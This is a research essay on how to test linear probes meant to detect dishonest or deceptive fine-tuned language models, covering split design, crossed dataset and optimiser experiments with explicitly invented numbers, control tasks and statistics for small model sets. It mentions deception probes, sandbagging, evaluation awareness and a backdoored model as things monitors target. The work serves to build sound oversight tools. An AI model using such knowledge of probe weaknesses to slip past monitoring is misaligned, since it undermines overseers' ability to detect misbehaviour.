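### What a random split cannot rule out

Suppose a team has 48 fine-tuned models and collects 100 activations from each. The usual test would shuffle all 4,800 activations, train the probe on 80% of them and test it on the rest. About 80 activations from each model would go into the training set and 20 into the test set, so the probe would be tested only on models whose activations were also used to train it.

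A linear probe could pass this test even if we labelled each model "red" or "blue" by coin toss, as long as each model has a run fingerprint. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the 48 models' average activations will almost certainly be linearly independent, so some direction w gives every red model's average a score of 1 and every blue model's average a score of 0. If each model's activations vary little around their average, the probe's AUROC on the held-out 20% will be close to 1.

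The random split shows that the probe works on new prompts, but any of the explanations could account for that. This is why Bersia and Gaintseva warned against overinterpreting their near-perfect probes for hidden words.

### Splitting by run and changing the seed

Splitting by run fixes this by putting all the activations from one model into either the training set or the test set. In the coin-toss example, the AUROC would then average about 0.5, because the training models' fingerprints don't help the probe label new models.

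The smallest change to the test model is a new seed. If the probe fails on a model trained with a new seed, it has probably learned a run fingerprint. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found that the same training loss with two LoRA seeds gave weight updates with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36. But the updates' strongest output directions had a similarity of 0.99, while their strongest input directions had a similarity of 0.07. The input directions differ because they depend largely on the random starting matrix A, which changes with the seed. A probe reads the outputs, so it could transfer between runs even when their weights look unrelated.

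*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found much the same with adapters trained to predict brain activity. Updates from different seeds were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.026), but the adapters computed nearly the same function. Run fingerprints still can't be ruled out, because the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained with different seeds pointed in different directions.

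Every run should have its own seed, so that an effect of a shared starting matrix A isn't mistaken for a general trace of training. In the weight-space experiments, two different losses produced almost identical updates (cosine similarity 0.996) when they shared a seed.

Each condition also needs several runs, because any one of them may be unusual. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed cheating, with ten runs for each of eight training recipes. It measured how many steps passed before a model cheated in at least half of its answers. Using five runs of a recipe to estimate the typical number of steps in the other five gave an average error of 24%.

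### Changing the dataset, the optimiser or both

Changing only the dataset leaves any optimiser trace in place, and changing only the optimiser leaves the dataset features. Changing both removes both kinds of mark, as well as any mark that appears only with a particular combination of dataset and optimiser.

One study gives some reason to expect marks of this last kind. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) tried to reconstruct training images from the weights of image classifiers. Models trained with Muon could give better reconstructions than models trained with SGD, while models trained with Adam resisted reconstruction more consistently. If something similar holds for activations in language models, the same dataset would leave a stronger mark with Muon than with Adam, and the optimiser would affect how well a probe transferred between datasets.

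### A worked example with 48 models

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team fine-tunes one base model to answer dishonestly, using four datasets (medicine, law, history and cooking), four optimisers (SGD, Adam, SOAP and Muon) and three seeds for each combination. This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 models. For each model, the team trains a probe to distinguish its activations from the base model's on the same prompts, then applies the probe unchanged to the other 47 models.

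To predict the results, let the average activation difference between a fine-tuned model and the base be

```
δ = c + g + d + p + q + r
```

This is the earlier additive model with the training trace divided into three parts. The concept term c and the common trace g are the same in all 48 models. The dataset term d changes with the dataset, p changes with the optimiser, and q is specific to one combination of dataset and optimiser. The fingerprint r differs in every run.

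For a difference-of-means probe, the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the scores, is

```
separation = (δ_train · δ_test) / (|δ_train| σ)
AUROC      = Φ(separation / √2)
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within one model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second line assumes that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the six terms are perpendicular, that all the differences δ have the same length, and that this length is 3σ. The separation is then 3 times the fraction of δ's squared length that comes from terms the two models share. If they share everything, the AUROC is 0.98.

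The full transfer matrix has a row and a column for each of the 16 combinations of dataset and optimiser. A corner with two datasets and two optimisers is enough to show the patterns. M stands for medicine, L for law, A for Adam and U for Muon. An X marks an AUROC of 0.98 and a dot marks 0.50. On the diagonal, the models used to train and test the probe differ only in their seed.

```
       Run           Dataset       Optimiser     Dataset and   Concept or
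       fingerprint   feature       trace         optimiser     common trace
       MA MU LA LU   MA MU LA LU   MA MU LA LU   MA MU LA LU   MA MU LA LU
MA     .  .  .  .    X  X  .  .    X  .  X  .    X  .  .  .    X  X  X  X
MU     .  .  .  .    X  X  .  .    .  X  .  X    .  X  .  .    X  X  X  X
LA     .  .  .  .    .  .  X  X    X  .  X  .    .  .  X  .    X  X  X  X
LU     .  .  .  .    .  .  X  X    .  X  .  X    .  .  .  X    X  X  X  X
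```

A real probe would probably detect a mixture. Suppose the concept contributes 30% of the squared length, the common trace 10%, the dataset 25%, the optimiser 10%, the particular combination of the two 15% and the individual run 10%. The same corner would then contain these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Medicine, Adam | Medicine, Muon | Law, Adam | Law, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Adam | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
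| Medicine, Muon | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Law, Adam | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Law, Muon | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The concept makes up less than a third of what the probe detects, even though every entry is well above 0.5. The lowest entry, 0.80, would by itself fairly support the claim that the probe generalises to new datasets and optimisers.

### Reading the main effects and the interaction

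The team can recover the invented percentages by averaging over all pairs of models that differ in the same way:

| Test model has a new | Pairs of models | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 96 | 2.70 | 0.972 |
| Seed and dataset | 432 | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| Seed and optimiser | 432 | 1.95 | 0.916 |
| Seed, dataset and optimiser | 1,296 | 1.20 | 0.802 |

Changing the dataset lowers the separation by 1.20, and changing the optimiser lowers it by 0.75. Changing both lowers it by 1.50, which is 0.45 less than the 1.95 expected if the two effects were independent. This difference is the interaction. The term q disappears when either factor changes, so adding the separate losses counts it twice. Dividing 0.45 by 3 gives the 15% that the example assigned to q. Subtracting 0.45 from each separate loss leaves 0.75 for the dataset and 0.30 for the optimiser, which correspond to their 25%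 and 10%.

The same calculation on the AUROCs gives an interaction of only 0.972 − 0.856 − 0.916 + 0.802 = 0.002, because the compression of the AUROC scale near 1 hides almost all of the effect. The team should therefore convert AUROCs to separations first or compare average scores directly.

Real terms won't be exactly perpendicular, and their lengths will vary between models. For instance, if datasets leave stronger marks on models trained with Muon, probes trained on those models will lose more when the dataset changes. An average over the whole matrix would hide this, so the team should also calculate the losses separately for each optimiser.

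Interactions can be large enough to make main effects useless. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took ten pretraining seeds and made ninety new combinations by pairing each seed's starting weights with the data order of every other seed. Some of the original seeds had produced models that generalised well after fine-tuning, but a seed's original result didn't predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights. The paper reports this as evidence of an interaction but doesn't estimate its exact size, because each combination had only one pretraining run. The 48-model design has three runs per combination, so it can compare the interaction with ordinary variation between runs.

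### Harmless fine-tunes and other comparison conditions

Even the full matrix can't separate the concept from a trace that all optimisers leave, because all 48 models contain both. The most useful models to add are harmless twins, fine-tuned on the same prompts with honest answers. One twin for each combination of dataset and optimiser would add 16 models. Haseeb and Tahir trained a harmless model on medical advice, but had no equivalent for their financial and sports models.

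In the invented example, a probe tested on a harmless model trained with a different dataset and optimiser can pick up only the common trace. The model's separation from the base is 0.30, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. Subtracting 0.30 from the 1.20 found in misbehaving models leaves 0.90, the part due to the concept. In a real experiment, this remainder would be an upper limit on the concept's contribution, because it would also include anything else that the dishonest answers shared and the honest ones lacked, such as a more confident tone.

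The team could also train the probe to distinguish each misbehaving model from its harmless twin instead of from the base. The difference of means would then largely cancel g, p and the part of d that comes from the prompts. This is better for building a working detector, but the original probe is more informative about training traces.

Shuffling the labels is a weaker check. The team should shuffle them between whole models, so that all activations from one model share a label, as in the coin-toss experiment. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores well above 0.5 on new runs, that suggests an error in the split. But a score near 0.5 doesn't show that a probe trained on the correct labels has learned the concept.

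*Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained probes to distinguish texts that a model had memorised from close paraphrases, always testing on a text left out of the probe's training. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%. But when both classes were paraphrases that the model had not memorised, accuracy reached roughly 70% in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. The paper counts only accuracy above this stricter baseline as a sign of memorisation.

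For fine-tuned models, a comparable baseline would use two sets of honest answers to the same prompts, worded in different styles. Researchers would fine-tune models on each set, train a probe to tell the two groups of models apart, and test it on models trained with new datasets and optimisers. Any success would come from differences in style, since neither group misbehaves.

Format needs its own comparison because rewriting medical advice as code considerably changed the misalignment direction in Li and colleagues' experiment. The team can test this without extra models by replacing the four subjects with two subjects in two formats, for example medicine and law, each as conversation and as code. Each dataset then shares its subject with one of the others, its format with another, and neither with the third. If the probe transfers to new subjects but not to new formats, most of d comes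 from the format.

Training order matters if the team fine-tunes each model in stages, for example on ordinary chat and then on dishonest answers. The dishonest answers would always be the most recent data, and a probe might detect that. With four datasets, A to D, the following four orders place each dataset once in every position and once directly after each of the others:

```
A B D C
B C A D
C D B A
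D A C B
```

Balancing each dataset's neighbours as well as its position is worthwhile because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that retraining on one dataset sometimes moved the datasets that had come after it in training. If a probe trained on one order detects recency, its scores on models trained in another order will depend on a dataset's position instead of its content.

### The same behaviour without fine-tuning

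All four optimisers start from the same weights and follow gradients of the same loss. If following those gradients leaves a trace, it may appear whichever optimiser is used. The harmless twins reveal the trace only if training on honest answers also leaves it. The team therefore also needs models that misbehave even though no optimiser has changed their weights.

The easiest way to get a dishonest model without fine-tuning is to instruct the base model to answer dishonestly. If the probe detects this model, it can't be relying only on changes to the weights. But it may be detecting the instruction, which affects the activations even if the team probes only the answer. It would help to add a control instruction with similar wording that asks for honesty, and to run the probe on identical answers after both instructions.

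Prompted models can also show their quirks on unrelated prompts more often than trained ones. In Szablewski and colleagues' model organisms, the prompted versions did so on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, far more often than the trained versions. A probe could therefore give different results on prompted and trained models simply because the prompted ones misbehave in more situations.

Steering is another option, but it can raise the probe's score automatically. If the team adds a steering vector v with strength α at the probed layer, the score becomes

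```
w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)
```

The last term is present even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Adding v at an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem, because the residual stream carries it forward. The team should subtract α(w·v) from the score and check whether the result is still higher than before v was added. They should also derive v from the base model alone, because a vector taken from a fine-tuned model could contain the trace they are trying to exclude.

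If the probe detects misbehaviour from all three sources (fine-tuning, prompting and steering), that is strong evidence that it detects the concept itself. A failure on prompted models is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning and prompting may produce dishonesty through different internal mechanisms. In that case, the probe could be detecting a real representation of dishonesty that only the fine-tuned models use.

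The reverse approach is to fit the probe before any fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes to two unmodified models' activations on 1,600 statements, and they reached AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out data. The researchers then applied the frozen probes to fine-tuned versions of the models, with an ordinary prompt and with three system prompts. A probe fitted this way can't have learned a fine-tuning trace, though such a trace could still shift its scores. It will also miss any representation that fine-tuning creates.

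The simplest trace a probe could detect is that the weights have changed at all. To test for this, the team could add random numbers to the base model's weights, matched in size to a typical fine-tuning update. If the probe labels the resulting model as fine-tuned, it is detecting weight changes in general.

### A new base model

All 48 models inherit the same directions from pretraining. A probe that relies on one of these directions, as the recency probes may, could keep working when the seed, dataset and optimiser change. Only a test on another base model can show whether the direction is more general.

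The team can't apply w directly to a second base model because its activations have different coordinates. As with realignment, they can fit a matrix A on unlabelled prompts, but here A should map the second base model's activations to the first's, with neither model fine-tuned. They then use the same A on fine-tuned versions of the second model. If they fitted A on the fine-tuned activations instead, it could cancel the shift caused by fine-tuning, and the probe relies on that shift.

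Success after this mapping would be strong evidence of a shared representation, provided that the probe does not fire on harmless fine-tunes of the second base model. Failure would be weak evidence against one, because a matrix fitted on ordinary text mostly reproduces the directions in which activations vary a lot and may lose weaker ones such as the recency direction. The team should first check that A can transfer a probe for something both base models clearly represent, such as the language of the text.

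Testing more fine-tuning seeds can't replace testing more base models. The pretraining-lottery paper also fine-tuned models from seven pretraining seeds, using 14 fine-tuning seeds for each, and the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well the models generalised.

Base models also differ in the optimiser used for pretraining. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers on mathematics, general instructions and code. On all three datasets, the optimiser that matched pretraining gave the best balance between learning the new task and remembering the old text. So if the base model was pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning it with Muon changes both the update rule and the match with pretraining. Separating their effects requires a base model pretrained with Muon.

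### Confounds of the design

Different optimisers need different learning rates. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared AdamW and Muon by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on four datasets. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its loss rose steeply at higher rates, so if both had used AdamW's rate, the comparison would have been between a well-tuned model and a badly tuned one.

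The difference in best learning rate can be far larger with SGD. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested whether student models picked up a teacher's preference for an animal. With LoRA, students trained with SGD picked up the preference at least as strongly as those trained with AdamW, but SGD's best learning rate was several hundred times higher. Researchers who had tried SGD only at AdamW's usual rates might have concluded that the effect depended on the optimiser.

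Tuning each optimiser separately creates another difficulty, because the learning rate affects the direction of the update as well as its size. In the weight-space experiments, a tenfold increase in the rate made the update only about three times as long and also rotated it, so that the two updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.55. An apparent trace of the optimiser could therefore be a trace of its learning rate. The team can check by training some models at two acceptable rates per optimiser. If changing the rate harms the probe as much as changing the optimiser does, the harm can't be attributed specifically to the optimiser.

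Models with equal losses can still differ in ways a probe might detect. At their best learning rates, O'Neill and colleagues' AdamW and Muon models had nearly the same loss and did about equally well on their tasks. However, the Muon models were better at following general instructions on all four datasets, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe could separate the optimisers by detecting how much general ability a model has lost. Qu and colleagues found that Muon damages Adam-pretrained models more when its updates are stronger.

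The team can't match learning rate, loss, update size, training time and behavioural strength all at once. Behavioural strength is the most important to match. They should record the other quantities for every run and check whether any of them predicts the probe's scores better than the choice of optimiser does.

Datasets can also differ in how much training they provide. O'Neill and colleagues used 5,000 examples from each dataset, but the number of tokens per example that the models learned from varied by a factor of about 20. In their LoRA experiments, the dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variance in final loss, while learning rate and batch size together explained almost none. Matching the number of tokens would keep the dataset term from partly measuring training length.

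Datasets can also be too similar. All four of those datasets came from one procedure, in which a model drafts an answer, an evaluator criticises it, and the model revises it until it passes. That was reasonable for a study of training settings, but in the crossed design any style these answers share would be present in all 48 models and would look like the concept or a common trace. The team should use at least two generators, preferably with some text written by people as well, and test whether the probe transfers between these sources. The texts used to collect activations shouldn't all come from one model either, a weakness that Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge in their own test answers.

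### Published experiments that come close

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned models with every combination of several optimisers and datasets, then applied one fixed probe to all of them. The closest study, by Ruan and colleagues, compared image models trained with Muon, Adam and SGD. It used linear probes, with three seeds, to measure how useful the models' features were for new tasks on four further datasets. However, the optimisers were used for pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and the study did not test whether a probe fitted on one model would work on another.

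Other studies have used parts of this design. Liu and colleagues crossed pretraining optimisers, fine-tuning optimisers and three datasets, but they measured losses and did not train probes. They also found that models pretrained with AdamW had sparser activations than models pretrained with Muon, so a probe might well be sensitive to the optimiser. O'Neill and colleagues crossed two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, with four datasets, but did not train probes either. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 240 runs with several training objectives and optimiser settings, but every run used AdamW, and only two of the models had repeated seeds.

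The hidden-word experiment of Bersia and Gaintseva includes a transfer matrix, but with only one optimiser and one seed. Adding a second optimiser and new seeds to their setup would probably be the quickest way to run the missing experiment.

### A cheaper version

Two datasets, two optimisers and three seeds give 12 misbehaving models, and one harmless twin for each pairing of dataset and optimiser brings the total to 16. This is enough to estimate the main effects of dataset and optimiser and their interaction, though only for those datasets and optimisers. The datasets should differ in subject, format and generator, because agreement between two similar datasets would mean little.

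Small models would further reduce the compute needed. Szablewski and colleagues have published their code and training data, and some of their 1-billion-parameter models needed only a few hundred examples to learn a quirk. A team could repeat two of those runs with a second optimiser and new seeds. Full fine-tuning would be better than LoRA here. Qu and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the performance gap between Adam and Muon, so a LoRA experiment might miss an optimiser trace that full fine-tuning would reveal.

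A team with an even smaller budget can start with the hardest tests and train further models only if they need them. The first step is to fit a probe on one misbehaving model and try it on the base model instructed to misbehave, which requires no further training. The next is to fine-tune three more models:

- one with a new seed only;
- one with a new seed, dataset and optimiser;
- a harmless model with that same new dataset and optimiser.

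If the probe fails on the new seed, it has probably learned a run fingerprint, and there is little point in continuing with it. If it works equally well on both misbehaving models and gives no alarm on the harmless one, neither the dataset nor the optimiser seems to matter much, and the team can use its remaining budget to repeat the result with other seeds. If it works on the new seed but does worse when both the dataset and the optimiser change, the team needs the models that change only one of them to find out which is responsible.

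## Controls and statistics for small sets of fine-tuned models

Even the full 48-model design is a small experiment, because extra prompts can't make up for having few models. If one training run happens to produce a model with unusually high probe scores, those scores will be high on most prompts, so going from a hundred prompts to a thousand adds little information.

### What a thousand prompts are worth

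Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring language models' cultural values, attributes to Kish:

```
design effect    = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
effective number = (number of models × m) / design effect
```

Here m is the number of prompts per model, and ρ is the within-model correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between models. With 48 models, 1,000 prompts each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the average of the 48,000 scores is only as precise as the average of 476 independent ones.

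| Models | Prompts per model | Total scores | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100 | 4,800 | 440 |
| 48 | 1,000 | 48,000 | 476 |
| 48 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 480 |
| 96 | 100 | 9,600 | 881 |

Scores from 48 models can't give more information than 48/0.1 = 480 independent scores, however many prompts the team adds. Doubling the number of models doubles that limit.

Grouping also has a large effect on standard errors in ordinary evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9.

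The strength of a claim about whole models depends on the number of models tested and hardly at all on the number of prompts. If the 16 harmless twins were independent, a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of giving no false alarms on any of them. Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers at the same 5% level takes 299 independent prompts without a failure.

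### Why four datasets are too few for a sign test

If a probe beats guessing on all four held-out datasets, the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the probability of four successes if success and failure were equally likely on each dataset, and it is the lowest p-value the test can give with four datasets. More seeds or prompts don't change this minimum, but a fifth dataset would lower it to 1/32. A t-test can give a smaller p-value because it uses the size of each result, but it assumes a normal distribution, and four values are too few to check that assumption.

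Permutation tests have a similar limit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained a probe on each of 25 reasoning tasks and applied it to the other 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 when both tasks were of the same type, such as logic, and 0.65 when they were of different types. The 600 transfers aren't independent, because many share a task, so the researchers shuffled the type labels among tasks, not among individual transfers. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

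The same test would be useless for the design with two conversational datasets and two code datasets. There are only three ways to divide four datasets into two pairs, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. With eight datasets, four in each format, there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four, so the minimum p-value is about 0.029.

### Resampling whole runs and datasets

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recomputing the result. For fine-tuned models, each draw should take a whole run with all its prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups like this. In a transfer matrix, drawing a run means including its entire row and column. If a sample contains the same run twice, the team should leave out the cells that test a probe on the run it was trained on.

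Resampling only one source of variation can be misleading. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of reducing gender bias in the language model BERT, with 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132.

Pairing models can recover some precision. In another comparison, Sellam and colleagues paired each BERT model with a further-trained version of itself, which removed much of the variation between seeds. Harmless twins allow a similar pairing by dataset and optimiser.

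If the claim concerns new datasets, the bootstrap should resample datasets as well as runs. With four datasets the resulting interval is crude, since about 1.6% of bootstrap samples will contain the same dataset four times. Formulas for clustered standard errors also become unreliable with so few groups. According to *GYROval*, they need about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 models a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated questions grouped by task, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

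### Separate random effects for dataset, optimiser and run

The design effect treats the 48 models as independent, but 12 of them share each dataset and 12 share each optimiser. A random-effects model gives each source of variation its own term. For one fixed probe applied to all the models, it is

```
score = μ + dataset + optimiser + run + noise
```

The model treats the dataset, optimiser and run effects as random draws with standard deviations σ_D, σ_O and σ_R, and σ_E is the standard deviation of the noise. With 1,000 prompts per model, the uncertainty in the overall average is

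```
variance = σ_D²/4 + σ_O²/4 + σ_R²/48 + σ_E²/48,000
```

If the four standard deviations are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the standard error is 0.16. Treating all 48,000 scores as independent would give 0.005, and adjusting only for the clustering of scores within models would give 0.054, about a third of the correct value. The dataset term contributes 87% of the variance, so adding datasets would reduce the standard error most. A fuller model would also include the interaction between dataset and optimiser, and the effect of each prompt, since all the models answer the same prompts.

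The main weakness is that four datasets are too few to estimate precisely how much datasets vary in general. Even if their effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ_D runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. It is also debatable whether SGD, Adam, SOAP and Muon are a random sample from any larger population. If the team only wants to draw conclusions about these four optimisers, it should treat the optimiser as a fixed effect.

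### Reporting the worst cell

A probe can have a good average score and still fail completely on some datasets. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard deception probe on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689, but it scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie and 0.374, below the 0.5 expected by chance, on lies told under pressure.

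The team should publish the full transfer matrix and report its lowest value alongside the average. The lowest of many noisy values will be low partly by chance, so they should average over seeds first and, if possible, retest the worst combination on new runs.

### Random labels and random directions

Controls on the probe itself answer a different question, which is how well it could score without detecting anything of interest. Control tasks come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word had a randomly chosen tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

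| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for this control task just memorises words, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The random labels should therefore match the shortcut researchers are worried about. Mehrafarin and Konstas suspected that their probes might detect how far the model had got in its reasoning, so they gave all activations at the same position the same random label. The control probes averaged 0.615, compared with 0.836 for the real ones.

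A probe trained on fine-tuned models can take a shortcut by identifying individual runs, so the team should shuffle labels between whole models. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) shows how large this effect can be in medical data. The study used voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. It shuffled the diagnoses between people but allowed recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets. The AUROC still centred on 0.95, and the true diagnoses did no better. The effect was smaller with more people.

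Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether the classes are so far apart that almost any probe would work, as with the untrained direction that reached 0.953 on Anthropic's backdoored model. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect conflicts between a text and what Qwen2.5-7B remembers, then applied it while the model split biographies into separate claims, sometimes correcting a year that Yen had altered. In the last layer, the probe separated corrected years from copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only in the last layer. When Yen drew random directions that matched how the test activations varied, the probe did not beat them in any layer.

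When random directions serve as a control for a probe, the spread of their scores matters more than the average. A direction and its reverse are about equally likely to be drawn, so the average AUROC will be close to 0.5 however easy the task is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for a probe that distinguishes test prompts from real use, and 0.517 for random directions. The 0.517 alone does not show that random directions rarely reach 0.816.

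### Text-only baselines

A classifier trained only on the text can reveal surface shortcuts. It usually uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), such a classifier detected flattering or overly agreeable answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. The gap was 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-based classifier did clearly worse than its probe on new datasets. Nguyen and colleagues tried even simpler baselines, including prompt length alone, which scored 0.584.

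If the two classes are checkpoints that read identical texts, a text-only classifier must score 0.5. This baseline becomes informative when each model writes its own answers, because a probe might then detect a model's writing style. The team should fit the baseline on the same training conditions as the probe and test it on the same held-out conditions, to see whether the style shortcut transfers. If the two score equally well, the probe may still be using something other than the words, but its score is not evidence of that.

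### Choosing the layer and the regularisation

The choice of layer can greatly change a probe's score. On the corrected and copied years, Yen's probe had an AUROC of 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. Choosing the layer by accuracy on the original training task would have led to layer 20, which scored 0.63. A researcher who picked the best layer on the test set could therefore have reported 0.98 instead of 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on the same dataset that gave their score of 0.816, so that score is probably somewhat too high.

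Natarajan and colleagues measured this kind of advantage for the prompts used to train deception probes. The prompt that did best on separate validation examples raised average AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best prompt for each test set after seeing the results raised it by 0.108.

Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. In the 48-model design, the team would set aside one dataset, say cooking. For every layer and regularisation strength, they would train probes on two of the other three datasets and test them on the third, repeating this so that each of the three is the test set once. They would keep the best setting, refit the probe on all three datasets and test it once on cooking. To test generalisation to new optimisers as well, they would also have to hold out an optimiser both when choosing the setting and in the final test.

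These splits must keep related examples together. Yen's training data contained pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Splitting them at random put some texts in the training set and their partners in the test set, which lowered accuracy at one layer to 24%, compared with 56% when the pairs were kept together. A misbehaving model and its harmless twin produce a similar pair when they answer the same prompt.

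### Probe capacity and the number of positive examples

A more flexible probe finds more patterns, including irrelevant ones. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the larger network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate on random labels. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and weight decay could make the networks more selective, while dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not do so reliably.

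How the researcher fits a linear probe also affects its direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions. For logistic regression, the two least similar versions had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama, compared with 0.99 for the difference of class means. If probes from two fine-tuned models are only modestly similar, the fitting may therefore explain part of the difference. The similarity between two probes fitted on the same model is a useful reference value.

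Misbehaviour may also be rare, which leaves few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that with 1 to 10 positives, adding many negatives raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Using a language model to double the number of positives also helped, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned that model's writing style. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their settings in advance because they had too few positives to set any aside for tuning.

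The number of examples a probe needs depends on the concept. Checkervarty measured how many synthetic examples a probe needed to achieve half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the instruction probes' AUROC by up to 0.21. A comparison of datasets or optimisers should therefore use the same number of positive examples in every condition, and a learning curve can show whether a weak probe just needed more data.

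### Reversed and failed transfers

An AUROC of 0.2 becomes 0.8 if the researcher reverses the probe's sign, but using the test labels to decide whether to reverse it guarantees a score of at least 0.5. Suppose the scores of uninformative probes are spread evenly between 0.09 and 0.91, roughly the range for Yen's random directions. Their average is 0.5, but reversing every probe that scores below 0.5 raises the average to about 0.7. Yen's probes scored 0.22 and 0.18 at two of the layers tested. Resampling the test claims put both scores significantly below chance, but both were within the range for random directions.

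If a probe's scores really do reverse between conditions, as may happen with some deception probes between roleplaying and sandbagging, the probe has still failed as a detector, so the team should report the original, unreversed value. They may reverse the probe if results on a separate validation condition support doing so, provided they then test it on a third condition.

A failed transfer also means little unless a probe retrained on the new condition succeeds. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave Qwen 2.5 7B several causal-reasoning tasks, and probes trained on other tasks did badly on them. But on one of these tasks, even a probe trained on it scored only 0.52, so the failures on that task don't show that the tasks use different directions. The evidence from Natarajan and colleagues is stronger, because probes retrained on each of their ten test sets reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. The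 information was therefore available, and the transferred probe had mostly failed to detect it.

The retrained probe also needs to be tested on a run it wasn't trained on. With three seeds per condition, the team can train it on two runs and test it on the third. A high score would still show only that the classes are separable. Yen's retrained probes reached 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, and they scored 1.00 even when comparing two versions of the biographies using only claims that agreed with their source.
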